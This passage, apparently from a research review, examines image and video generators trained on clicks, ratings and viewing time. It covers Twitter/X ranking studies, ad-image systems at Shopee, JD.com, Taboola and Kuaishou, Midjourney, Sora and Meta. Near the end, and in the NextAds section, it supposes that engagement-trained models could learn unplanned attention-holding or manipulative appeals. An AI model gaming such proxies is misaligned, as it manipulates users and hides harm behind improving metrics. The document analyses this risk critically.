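Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking chose, which it did by predicting engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

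People rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent ones, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have seen a small improvement and missed the problem with political tweets. An image service could make the same mistake if its portraits got better while its diagrams got worse.

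The type of engagement matters too. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for posts that X's ranking favoured.

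Users' own likes and reposts correlated with their values, at 0.22 to 0.41. Their replies showed almost no correlation, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and X then shows them more such posts. They describe this as a runaway feedback loop but did not test whether it causes the mismatch. The figures for users' own engagement come from only 149 people.

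If people share a portrait with seven fingers to mock it, a system that counts every share as approval would train the model to make more like it.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Milli and colleagues note that economists usually trust revealed preferences more than stated ones. What people say may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think a researcher wants. Expert ratings can be unreliable too. Khurana and colleagues cite a study in which expert marketers' judgments correlated only weakly with how well advertisements did. They also argue that scores such as PickScore reflect the tastes of people who make pictures and miss what viewers respond to. Unlike a rating, a remix shows that somebody found a use for a picture.

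Stated preferences are biased too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the collected tweets by what each person said they wanted, the selection became less angry and hostile. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

How well users' behaviour measures an image's quality depends on whose goal the image serves. A purchase is close to an advertiser's goal, so it is better evidence than a rating. For someone illustrating a children's book, strangers' clicks are very weak evidence that an image suits the book.

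Many social media platforms already combine engagement data with survey answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. But platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so engagement still dominates their rankings. An image service that updated its model every few hours would probably have the same problem, because each update would include thousands of clicks for every survey answer.

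## Field tests of advertising images trained on clicks

Advertising companies openly train image generators to earn clicks and test the results on real shoppers, whereas EngageNet's gains were only predicted. They usually measure the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen (impressions). Most published tests found that the new images earned more clicks. None reported whether shoppers returned more goods, complained more, lost trust in the ads or stopped using the site.

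### Ten rounds against a click predictor

*A New Creative Generation Pipeline for Click-Through Rate with Stable Diffusion Model* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes CG4CTR, a system for the online marketplace Shopee. Sellers there often photograph products against plain white. CG4CTR finds the product in the photograph, masks it, and has Stable Diffusion paint a new background. The product's pixels stay the same, because an unrestricted model might turn a pair of shoes into socks.

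The system then improves its backgrounds in repeated rounds:

1. A prompt model chooses words for the background, such as "minimalistic", to suit the product and the shopper's age and gender.
2. Stable Diffusion, with a low-rank adapter, paints ten versions.
3. A reward model predicts the CTR of each version, and the software keeps the best five. This network learned from real clicks beforehand and doesn't change during the rounds.
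4. The software trains the adapter on the best five in one round, and in the next it trains the prompt model to tell the words that describe the winners from those that describe the losers.

This is the curated loop, except that a network selects the pictures instead of people. Because each round keeps five pictures out of ten, no kind of picture can more than double its share in a round. The adapter trains in five of the ten rounds, so if it copied the selected pictures perfectly, a rare kind of background could become up to 32 times as common.

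All ten training rounds took place offline, before any picture went online. Yang and colleagues then uploaded five pictures for each product, across five product categories. A simple bandit, an algorithm that learns from responses which option to show, chose the picture each shopper saw. It usually showed the picture with the best record and occasionally a random one. The table compares the results with those of the sellers' original pictures. All gains are relative, so a 10% gain raises a CTR of 2% to 2.2%.

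| Version of CG4CTR | CTR gain | Revenue gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| After five rounds | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| After ten rounds | 10.4% | 9.7% |

This is rare evidence that repeatedly training a generator on its own selected output can raise real clicks as well as predicted ones. The gains were smaller in the last five rounds than in the first five, and ten rounds are too few to show whether the gains would have stopped or reversed.

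For women's bags, the last five rounds raised the CTR gain from 10.7% to 12.9% but the revenue gain only from 4.2% to 4.3%, so the extra clicks apparently brought in almost no money. But this is only one category, reported without error margins, and for women's shoes revenue rose more than clicks did. Yang and colleagues also don't define revenue. If it means the fees sellers pay Shopee for each click, it could rise even if nobody bought anything more.

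Tailoring pictures to groups of shoppers accounted for almost a third of the gain in click-through rate, which was 10.4% with information about users and 7.2% without it. The prompt model tended to use "electronic" for younger shoppers and "minimal" for older ones. Separate pictures for each group could slow the narrowing predicted in theory, since the larger group's taste would not displace the smaller group's.

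### Clicks and mismatched backgrounds

The Chinese retailer JD.com tested a similar system on far more kinds of product. A language model that can read pictures described a suitable background, and Stable Diffusion then drew it (Chen, Feng and colleagues, *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025). The researchers trained only the language model, because a new description changed the picture much more than fine-tuning the image model did.

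Their reward model looks at two pictures of the same product and predicts which has the higher CTR. It was right for 58.6% of test pairs from JD.com's kind of data, while general models such as GPT-4o did little better than guessing. The software had the prompt model write two descriptions per product and let the reward model pick a winner, $y^+$, and a loser, $y^-$. It then trained the prompt model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

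$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid d)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid d)}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the product's picture and details, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and a frozen reference model assign to a description, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls as the current model makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

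Nothing in this loss requires the background to suit the product. If a running track earns clicks for sports shoes, the model may start putting face cream on a running track. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second loss that keeps the winning description and changes the product:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid d)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid \tilde d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid \tilde d)}\right)$$

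The mismatched product $\tilde d$ is the original with either 75% of its picture hidden or text from another product. To lower this loss, the model has to make the running track more likely for shoes than for face cream.

Advertising professionals judged whether product and background matched in pictures of 1,000 products. Before click training, 84.2% matched. After five passes of plain DPO, only 59.7% did. The second loss prevented most of this drop, with 79.8% matching.

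Chen and colleagues then ran a one-week test across 44 product categories, with more than 10 million impressions. Pictures from plain DPO had a 5.7% higher CTR than pictures from the model before click training, and those from the full method had a 7.4% higher CTR. For digital products, however, plain DPO did better, with a gain of 5.8% compared with 3.2% for the full method.

Plain DPO comes close to meeting the first two conditions for runaway optimisation, since clicks rose while an independent judgment of the pictures got worse. But professionals had removed the mismatched pictures before the online test. At the match rates above, they would have to reject about 40% of the pictures from plain DPO and 20% from the full method. The click figures therefore measure the model and the human screening together, and don't measure how shoppers would react to the removed pictures.

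In a separate A/B test, which randomly splits traffic between two versions, adding the full method's pictures to the site raised CTR by 2% across more than 60 million impressions. The 2% is a better guide to business value than the 7.4%, which measures the improvement over an earlier version of the same generator.

### Learning from the clicks themselves

A reward model that is right 58.6% of the time gives a poor training signal. Predictors of engagement can also fail badly at picking a single winner. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) tested written marketing messages at Meta, and the message their predictor rated highest finished 43rd out of 50. They used the predictor only to help a language model write better candidates, without retraining the model, and used a bandit algorithm to choose among the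 candidates based on live responses.

JD.com's newer system, ECC, drops the click predictor and learns from shoppers' actual clicks (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*). The researchers started with over 550,000 ads, used a vision-language model to label features such as layout and wording, and kept 28 features that were associated with click-through rate. A language model learned to suggest edits by comparing less-clicked and more-clicked ads for the same product. An image editor made the edits, professionals reviewed the results, and JD.com showed the edited ads to shoppers.

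Their clicks produced 68,704 pairs of better and worse suggestions, which Zhang and colleagues used to retrain the suggestion model. Each suggestion lists several edits whose order doesn't affect the picture, so the researchers added a penalty if the model rated a suggestion differently after its edits were shuffled. This discourages the model from learning patterns in the wording that have nothing to do with the picture.

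ECC is the closest of these image systems to continuous updating, because people's reactions to its own output changed the next version. But Zhang and colleagues describe only one such round, and the image editor did not change. Repeating the round every few days would make ECC a continuously updated system, although each round would need new traffic and another professional review.

In a one-week test in 44 categories, with about 20 million impressions, ECC's edited ads had a 6.86% higher CTR than the originals. Edits suggested by Google's Gemini raised CTR by about 5.5%, so most of ECC's improvement may not require training on JD.com's clicks. Plain DPO raised it by only 0.68%, a surprisingly large gap from ECC for a penalty on word order to explain. Zhang and colleagues also say they used feedback from the 20 million impressions both to build the training pairs and to evaluate the methods,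 so it is unclear how fully they separated the training and evaluation data.

The method from Chen and colleagues gained 0.20% in this test. This probably understates what the method can do, because it was designed to describe backgrounds, and here its suggestions went to an image editor that worked on existing ads.

### Placement, backgrounds and a bandit

Generated backgrounds can earn more clicks without any training on clicks. The advertising company Taboola tested them in retargeting, which shows people products from shops they have already visited. Czapp, Jani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Product Image Generation and Recommendation at Scale for Personalized E-commerce*, tested the parts of the system in three phases:

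| Phase | Comparison | CTR gain |
|---|---|---|
| I | Product repositioned and resized on white, against the original picture | about 5% |
| I | Product repositioned on a generated background, against the original picture | about 15% |
| II | Improved generator, against the original picture | about 4% to 40% |
| III | Bandit choosing the background prompt, against a random choice | about 5% |

About a third of the 15% gain in Phase I came from placement alone. A test that compared an image system's output only with sellers' original photographs would count that third as part of the system's gain, even if its backgrounds added nothing. In Phase II, the gain depended heavily on the shop's products, where the ads appeared and the quality of the original pictures.

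Phase III is the only part that learned from clicks. The team wrote three suitable prompts for each product category, and a bandit called LinUCB chose among them. In its standard form, LinUCB gives each prompt $a$ the score

$$\hat\theta_a^{\top}x+\alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}$$

and shows the prompt with the highest score. The list $x$ describes the user, product and placement, $\hat\theta_a$ holds weights fitted to past clicks, and the first term is the predicted CTR. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A_a$ grows each time the prompt appears, so the bonus shrinks as evidence builds up, and $\alpha$ sets its size.

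Without any information about context, the bonus is about $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ impressions. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1. A garden background with a CTR of 3% after 10,000 impressions scores 0.031, and a kitchen background with a CTR of 2.5% after 100 impressions scores 0.035. The bandit shows the kitchen because, with so few impressions, its true CTR may be higher than 2.5%. If the kitchen still has a CTR of 2.5% after 400 impressions, its score falls to 0.030 and the bandit switches to the garden.

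The bandit can continually adapt its choice of background, but it can't drift far because clicks never change the image model or add a prompt. At worst, everyone sees the most clickable of three backgrounds that the team had already approved, and resetting the bandit would restore the old behaviour. The same restriction also limits the benefit, since the bandit can't find a fourth background that shoppers would like more.

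Czapp and colleagues report that conversions, such as purchases, and the cost per conversion also improved, but they give no figures. They point out that viewers probably overlook small flaws in an ad because it is rarely what they came to see. A user who asked for a picture would be less likely to overlook them, so a high click-through rate in advertising is weak evidence about quality in an image service.

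### Personalised video ads at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has a system that uses clicks and viewing time in making video ads. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the system on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. The system makes advertisements for particular products, unlike Meta's Vibes, which is a feed of AI-generated videos.

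The system describes each video by two short sequences of codes, one for its content and one for its style. A recommender predicts the codes of videos that a particular user would like. A language model then turns the codes and the product details into a shot-by-shot script, whereas an ordinary recommender would look for an existing video with similar codes. Three software agents plan the pictures, sound and effects, and call existing video-generation models to make the ad.

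Viewing data change the ads quickly through the recommender and slowly through retraining. The recommender trains continuously on impressions, clicks, viewing time and purchases. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), which describes the system that Cheng and colleagues build on, reports that the recommender's updated weights reach the live service in real time. A change in viewing habits can therefore quickly lead to a request for a different kind of ad.

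The script model and the agents change less often, in periodic batches, though Cheng and colleagues don't say how often. Both train on real reactions, supplemented by predicted ones because clicks and purchases are sparse and delayed. When people watch the generated ads, their reactions enter the next training data. Cheng and colleagues describe no updates to the video-generation models, so users' reactions change the instructions for a video but not the weights of the model that generates it.

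For the agents, the reward for a generated video is

$$R = R_{\text{feedback}} - \lambda_a\max(0,\tau_a-R_a) - \lambda_q\max(0,\tau_q-R_q)$$

where $R_a$ measures how well the video matches the user's predicted interests and $R_q$ measures its quality. A video that falls below either threshold $\tau$ loses reward. The software adjusts the weights $\lambda$ during training according to how far the videos miss the thresholds. Above both thresholds, only users' real and predicted reactions count. The thresholds are set high, at 1.1 standard deviations above the average for the model before this training. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 86% of the earlier model's videos would fail each one.

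These limits are stricter than any in the other advertising systems, but neither is a fully independent check on engagement. The interest score measures how closely a video matches codes that the recommender learned from the same clicks and viewing time. If the recommender drifts toward lurid videos, a lurid ad will match its codes. The quality score comes from networks that the agents could learn to exploit.

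A KL penalty also keeps the script model and agents close to a frozen reference. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether later batch updates keep the same reference, so it is unclear how far the penalty limits total drift.

| Version | Ad revenue, against an older recommender | Against the newer recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recommender | +3.526% | baseline |
| With separate codes for content and style | +4.460% | +0.902% |
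| Full system with generated videos | +5.462% | +1.870% |

The main result is a 1.87% gain in ad revenue. About half of it came from the new codes, before the system generated any videos, and the rest of the system added just under 1%. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless credit the gain to personalised video generation. They do not say how long the test ran.

Human judges, including Kuaishou's advertising clients, preferred the generated videos in 52.9% of comparisons and videos from a fixed production process in 34.4%. They compared finished videos once, so their choices are useful evidence of quality at one moment, but not of how people feel after months of such ads.

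According to Cheng and colleagues, the system "currently serves nearline rather than in real time". It makes videos in the background and stores them. The recommender needs about a tenth of a second, while planning and making a video takes about three minutes. If no stored video matches a user's codes, the system shows the nearest one and queues the missing video.

### A proposal to refine each ad after the last

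A more ambitious design would adjust a person's next ad based on their reaction to the last one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose such a system for video in *NextAds*, which includes demonstrations and small automatic tests but no live deployment.

In the proposal, one agent plans an ad from the user's history and a second makes it. A third checks the ad's quality, safety and use of personal information, and can reject it or ask for changes. After the ad has run, a fourth agent uses viewing time and purchases to revise the plan for the next one. If someone swipes away early, for instance, the next ad might open faster. The system would also record which openings and stories had worked on that user, so it could adapt over many viewings without changing any model's weights.

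Xu and colleagues tested ad planning and creation with two sets of 50 user histories, one for stand-alone ads and one for ads inserted into another video, and paired each history with five products. Google's Gemini scored the results from 0 to 10. For stand-alone ads, personalising the content raised its match with the user's interests from 1.52 to 5.09, while variety among ads for the same user fell slightly, from 7.10 to 6.57. For inserted ads, variety fell from 9.64 to 2.80, partly because the test required all five personalised ads for a user to blend into the same video.

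Variety fell before any feedback entered the loop, so live reactions could narrow the range of ads further. Xu and colleagues list filter bubbles and tiredness with repeated ads as risks, and suggest adding controlled randomness. They also warn that a system could unduly influence purchases by learning which appeals work on each person. Monitoring for a drop in click rate would not reveal this problem, because a more manipulative ad might well earn more clicks.

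### What the systems changed and measured

The next table shows how each image or video system used feedback. None of the reported results include returns, complaints, trust or long-term use.

| System | What feedback changed | How often | What limited the change | Field results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG4CTR (Yang and colleagues) | Image adapter and prompt model | Ten rounds before upload | Product pixels stayed fixed | CTR and revenue |
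| JD.com's background generator (Chen and colleagues) | Prompt model | One training run of five passes | Product-matching loss, frozen reference, professional screening | CTR |
| ECC (Zhang and colleagues) | Model that suggests edits | One round on real clicks | Frozen reference, professional review | CTR |
| Taboola's generator (Czapp and colleagues) | Choice among three prompts | During the live test; interval not given | Fixed prompts and image model, human intervention if needed | CTR; conversions and costs without figures |
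| Recommendation as Generation (Cheng and colleagues) | Recommender, script model and planning agents | Recommender continuously, the rest in periodic batches | Quality and interest thresholds, KL penalty | Ad revenue |
| NextAds (Xu and colleagues) | Plan for the next ad and stored user history | Proposed between viewings | Automatic checks before release | None |

### Why a short test can miss slow drift

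Large tests measure small differences in clicks precisely. Suppose 60 million impressions are split evenly between two versions with a CTR of about 3%. If every impression were independent, the standard error of the relative difference would be about 0.15%, so a 2% gain would be far too large to be due to chance. But more impressions in the same week make the estimate more precise only for that week, and give no information about the following months.

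Novelty can inflate an early result. Suppose a new style of ad starts with a 10% gain, made up of 2 lasting points and 8 points from novelty that halve every two weeks. A one-week test would find an average gain of about 8.8%, but after three months the gain would be only 2.1%. Advertising researchers already know that repetition matters. *Creative4U* (2025), a paper on choosing ad images for the Taobao marketplace, cites a model that estimates users' fatigue from the ads they have seen and how similar those ads were.

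Some harm also takes longer to appear than the test lasts. A flattering background might persuade someone to buy a lamp that looks wrong at home. The test records the click immediately, but the shopper may return the lamp after the test has ended, and their lost trust may show only in their next few purchases.

A test can miss a loss of trust, even one that occurs while it is running, if the loss affects both versions. When each impression is randomised, the same shopper may see ads from both versions. If misleading pictures in one version make her ignore all ads on the site, clicks fall for both and the difference between them hardly changes. Assigning each person to one version for the whole test reduces this problem, but the versions can still affect each other because people talk to one another and sellers may copy the winning style.

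An A/B test compares two fixed versions, so it can miss drift that builds up over many, and this is the most serious problem for continuous updating. Suppose each update raises CTR by 2% and lowers repeat purchases by 0.3%, and the test can detect only changes in repeat purchases of 1% or more. Every update would pass, but after 25 updates CTR would be 64% higher and repeat purchases 7% lower.

A long-term holdout would reveal this kind of drift. The company would keep a small random group of people on the original images for months and compare their purchases, returns, complaints and continued use with everyone else's. The same people would have to stay on those images as new versions came out, because moving them to each new release would again hide the total change. Zhang and colleagues expect ECC to bring in about 117 million yuan a year, so keeping 5% of that traffic on the original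 images for a year would cost roughly 6 million yuan in lost revenue.

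## What is known about image products and generated feeds

Consumer image companies publish much less about their feedback systems than advertising researchers do, and most of what they disclose is in announcements and interviews. Midjourney uses customers' ratings to improve new models, and OpenAI used reactions to rank videos in its Sora app. In the statements below, no company describes changing a generator's shared weights every few hours or days in response to clicks or viewing time.

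### Midjourney's rating rounds

Midjourney asks its users to rate pictures before it releases a model. According to Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!*, people saw two pictures at a time and chose the one they found more beautiful. The prompts were a random selection from the community. The company deliberately made the pictures plain, and some of them bad, because it wanted users to label "junk".

Later rounds had narrower aims. In *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, Midjourney collected ratings for one day on prompts that asked for lettering. It used round 3 to learn what was good, after an earlier round on what was bad. In the final round, people compared very different styles so that the company could calibrate its personal profiles for the new version.

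Midjourney continues to collect user ratings between versions. In *V8.1 Updates*, it told users that their ratings were helping it improve V8.2. In *High-res rating*, it asked for comparisons at 2K resolution, which no earlier rating round had covered.

This feedback loop works by periodic retraining. Midjourney collects deliberate judgments, trains on them and releases a numbered version, and each release takes work. In a 2023 talk transcribed in CEOInterviews' *David Holz on model development*, Midjourney's founder said the company could collect more ratings, improve version 5 and call the result 5.5, but that this might distract it from version 6. Version 7 was the company's first new image model in nearly a year, according to Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model*. Smaller releases such as V8.2 may come closer together.

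Midjourney's feedback loop is also less direct than the one in the theory. The company warned raters that the pictures did not represent the coming model, so people were judging images made for rating rather than the latest version's output for their own prompts. That should slow any drift that depends on a model training on its own popular images.

Midjourney has not said in these announcements whether it trains a reward model on the ratings, how much weight it gives them, or what tests a new version must pass. It also does not mention learning from which pictures users enlarge, although those choices would give it far more data than rating rounds do.

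Deliberate ratings are still a proxy. For example, Midjourney asks users which picture is more beautiful, but a beautiful picture may leave out half of the prompt. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who rated 5,445 pairs, stopped looking at the prompts because good-looking pictures often didn't match them. He also had to force himself not to pick glossy but unoriginal pictures, especially after many ratings. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people in a long rating session can end up judging pictures almost as quickly as they would click on them.

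### A default style and personal profiles

A prompt such as "a cat in a field" leaves the light, colours and style undecided. Midjourney says its model fills these gaps with preferences of its own, which generally reflect the combined preferences and biases of the Midjourney community (reported in The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*).

In practice, the community influences the model through the people who rate images. Gwern easily reached the daily list of top raters, which he took as a sign that too few people were rating. In *V7 Rating Party*, Midjourney asked users to fill in a demographic survey to help it balance its "default aesthetics" across the types of people in the community, but it did not explain the method there. Weighting the ratings could reduce the influence of an overrepresented group, but it can't recover the tastes of people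 who left because they disliked the style.

Personal profiles are another way to avoid the default. When Midjourney first tested them in 2024, users needed at least 200 ratings or likes. Midjourney later lowered the minimum to 40 ratings, and a profile becomes fairly stable by 200 and improves further by 2,000, according to its *Profiles and Moodboards*. Users can set a profile's strength from 0 to 1,000 and use other people's profiles by adding a code to the prompt, according to Midjourney's help page *Personalization*.

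Profiles are a form of live adaptation, because new ratings can change a user's pictures without a new release of the model. Niji Journey's *Introducing Personalization* (2024) describes a related service, where a user's code changes as they rate more pictures but each existing code keeps recreating the same style. A user who dislikes the change can therefore return to an earlier code, and nobody else's default pictures change.

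The feedback loop within a profile is probably weak too. Most of a profile's data come from pairs of pictures that the company selects, so a profile that produces more watercolours does not automatically put more of them in the next rating session. Likes could feed a profile's output back into its data if people mostly liked pictures that their own profiles had produced.

Midjourney has not disclosed what a profile consists of. Linus Lee, who writes the blog thesephist, guesses it is a low-rank adapter or a steering vector (a fixed adjustment to the network's internal numbers during generation). Either would leave the shared weights unchanged.

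It's also unclear how well profiles work. Gwern found that his helped counter the usual "Midjourney look" of many colours and a single centred figure, but that ratings after about the first 400 added very little. He blames the choice of pairs of pictures, because an answer that software can already predict with 95% confidence carries less than 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit when both answers are equally likely. Another user replied that after about 2,000 ratings his profile had captured some of his main tastes, even though he disliked most of the pictures he had rated.

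Midjourney has made personalization profiles more prominent over time, and version 7 was the first to turn them on by default. The standard look of version 8 was unfinished at its early release. Midjourney said users would get the most from that model by turning personalization up to its maximum, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation*. Heavy use of profiles could keep the community's average taste from dominating everyone's pictures, though newcomers would still start with the default look.

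### When honest comparisons favour busy pictures

Lee argues in another post on thesephist that preference tuning (further training on people's choices) has made image models less varied. He generated a few hundred pictures with Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model that he says never had such training. DALL-E 2 used colour in more surprising ways and interpreted vague prompts more inventively. Midjourney filled nearly the whole picture with detail and took prompts literally. Lee saw similar tendencies in other recent models, including Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3.

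Lee's first explanation is that raters are asked the wrong question. People comparing two pictures tend to choose the brighter and more detailed one, just as shops set display televisions to their brightest and most vivid settings because those look best side by side. Raters may not want every picture they see to look like that, but they aren't asked about that. Lee thinks the right question is whether a world with one model would be better than a world with the other, which no rater can answer from a single pair.

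The second explanation is that training on feedback pulls a model toward "attractors", kinds of picture that reliably score well. If 2% of waterfall photographs contain rainbows, a model trained only to match photographs should put rainbows in about 2% of its waterfalls. A model trained for high ratings will add more if raters like rainbows. If raters favored rainbows by a mild 6 to 5, as in the earlier two-style example, the share would grow from 2% to about 66% in 25 rounds.

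Lee says his comparison is not rigorous and names two other differences between the models that could explain the result. DALL-E 2 learned from different data, and it removes noise from pixels directly, whereas the newer models work on a compressed form of the picture. Comparing one model before and after preference tuning would be a much better test. Hong and colleagues did this in laboratory experiments, and training on a human-preference score produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, as Lee would expect. Lee overstates the contrast when he says untuned models match their data exactly, since Vats and colleagues found large copying errors without any human selection.

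The first explanation matters most for continuous updating, because it applies even if every choice honestly reflects what users like. Replacing clicks with deliberate ratings would therefore not solve the problem. A developer could instead show people 20 pictures from each model and ask which collection they prefer, so that sameness would count against a model.

Gwern proposes training image generators to maximise the quality of the best picture in a batch, since that is what matters to someone who makes several and keeps one. Suppose model A's pictures have an average quality of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and model B's have an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If both follow bell curves, A wins about 69% of single comparisons, but the best of four pictures averages about 7.1 for B and only 6.5 for A. The usual training on single comparisons would therefore favour A,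 although B would be better for someone who keeps the best of four. Gwern notes that training for the maximum is harder, partly because the obvious version of the calculation is not differentiable.

### Users who learn to write for the model

People adjust to image generators as well. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, collected sequences of prompts in which Midjourney users kept rewording a request after seeing the results. The prompts predictably converged toward particular traits. The researchers found initial evidence for two possible reasons, that users noticed details they had forgotten to specify and that they learned what kind of language produced better pictures.

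Users' own learning makes it harder to measure whether the model has improved. If regular users learn to avoid requests that the model handles badly, they will reject fewer pictures, and the developer may credit an update for progress that the users made. Comparing newcomers' first prompts and first results across versions would separate the two effects better than comparing the acceptance rate among all users.

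Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that prompts may reflect a particular model's preferences rather than what people meant or how they would naturally express it, which is a problem for anyone reusing the data for training. Midjourney's rating rounds use random community prompts. Some of these probably come from people who had adapted to earlier versions, so an old model's strengths could influence which requests the next one is trained to handle. No study has measured the size of this effect at Midjourney.

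*Our Image Generation Model is Cursed*, by the small art company Asycd, describes problems from a more direct reuse of prompts. The company's generator, TEV1, originally drew on a fixed collection of prompts for every picture. The results had become stale, so the company began storing new prompts and using them to guide later pictures for everyone. The same prompt and visual interpretation then kept recurring, recent material dominated, and the pictures became less coherent as the system altered repeated ideas to make them more unusual.

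The company also warns that explicit and biased content "can grow" in such a system, but its examples are of repetition and incoherence. The earlier post is unsigned, though Asycd (2025) names Temi Abbass as the company's founder. The post is an unverified self-report without measurements. The system used retrieval, looking up stored material during generation, so the model's weights did not change. It also did not select prompts by clicks or likes. The case shows how reusing users' input could cause repetition even without a push for engagement.

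### Sora's feed

In a feed of generated videos, both the generator that makes the videos and the ranker that selects which ones each user sees could learn from users' reactions. OpenAI's Sora app had both systems, and the company described its ranker in some detail.

When the app launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora 2* that the company wanted to avoid the degenerate case of an "RL-optimized slop feed". The phrase could refer to using reinforcement learning (RL) to train the ranker, the generator or both. Altman said that the app should optimise for long-term satisfaction, and that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for having used it. If they didn't, he said, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would close the service if those failed.

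OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) described a ranking meant to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and videos from people the user knew over videos from strangers. The ranker could use views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something, along with the user's location and ChatGPT history. It predicted whether someone would enjoy a video and want to make something from it. OpenAI also reserved the right to remove low-quality posts made mainly as "engagement bait". The document did not mention using any of these signals to train the video model.

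Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* reports that nearly everyone who got into the app made a video on the first day, people made one on about 70% of their return visits, and 30% of people posted to the feed. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, took these figures as evidence that optimising for creation was working. But they come from the app's early period, when novelty was probably high. Making videos is also a kind of engagement, so someone who compulsively makes 50 a day would improve the figures without being better off.

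Altman's question of whether users felt Sora had improved their lives over the past six months would have been a more independent check. He also promised periodic checks on how Sora affected users' mood and wellbeing, but OpenAI published no results from them on its later page about the feed.

In the same interview, Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said that the app and the version for outside developers used the model in the same state. This suggests that the app did not have a separate model that learned from its feed. OpenAI could still have used reactions from the app to train the shared model, but Peebles did not say whether it did.

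A feed can become less varied even if the generator is never updated. When Sora's developers tested a feature called cameos, which puts a real person's likeness into a video, their internal feed soon consisted entirely of videos of one another. A week later they were still making little else. This shows how quickly people can copy a popular format when they can make a video by writing one sentence. It isn't an example of declining satisfaction, because the developers liked the change and took it as a sign that the product would succeed.

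Remixing strengthens this effect, because each popular video becomes the starting point for others. Peebles made one video of somebody packaged as an action figure, and people remixed it thousands of times. The ranker determines what people see, which affects what they ask for next, so reactions can change the content of the feed even though the model's weights stay fixed. The theory of the curated loop roughly describes this process if people's prompts take the place of retraining.

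The Sora product has not been available since 26 April 2026. OpenAI gave no reason in the notice on its feed page, so the notice does not show whether users' long-term satisfaction was a factor.

### Vibes and Muse Image

Meta introduced Vibes, its feed of AI-generated video, inside the Meta AI app in September 2025. Social Media Today reported that Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico in early 2026. Meta said it wanted to build on "strong early traction" and offer "a more focused and immersive environment", but it did not say in that statement what the ranking optimises for or whether users' reactions train the models that make the videos.

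Meta also reported that the amount of content made in its AI app had tripled in a year. Social Media Today points out that the comparison is misleading, because Vibes had given people an easy way to make AI videos only that autumn. The increase is evidence that people used the new feature, but it doesn't show that the videos had become more engaging.

Meta has since released its own image generator, Muse Image. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) that it trained the model with reinforcement learning, but doesn't say where the reward came from. It could have come from paid raters, automatic checks, reactions on Meta's apps or some combination of these. Muse Image works in the Meta AI app, on WhatsApp in some countries and in Instagram Stories in the United States, so Meta could collect reactions to the model's pictures on a very large scale. That makes continuous updating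 possible, but it isn't evidence that Meta does it.

Meta reports that Muse Image learned during training to inspect its drafts and then edit them, start again or use a different tool, although nobody had designed this behaviour. It emerged because corrected pictures earned a higher reward, and it improved the results in Meta's internal comparisons. If the reward were viewing time, the same process could produce methods of holding attention that nobody had planned. These would be harder to recognise as a problem because the reported metric would improve.

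### Karpathy's argument about direct optimisation

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that generated video could become far more engaging than TikTok. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes the argument at length. On an ordinary platform, people make the videos, slowly learn what viewers like, and rely on a ranker to find the right audience. For a user $u$, the ranker can only choose the highest-scoring of the $N$ videos that exist:

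$$v^*=\arg\max_{v\in\{v_1,\dots,v_N\}} s(u,v)$$

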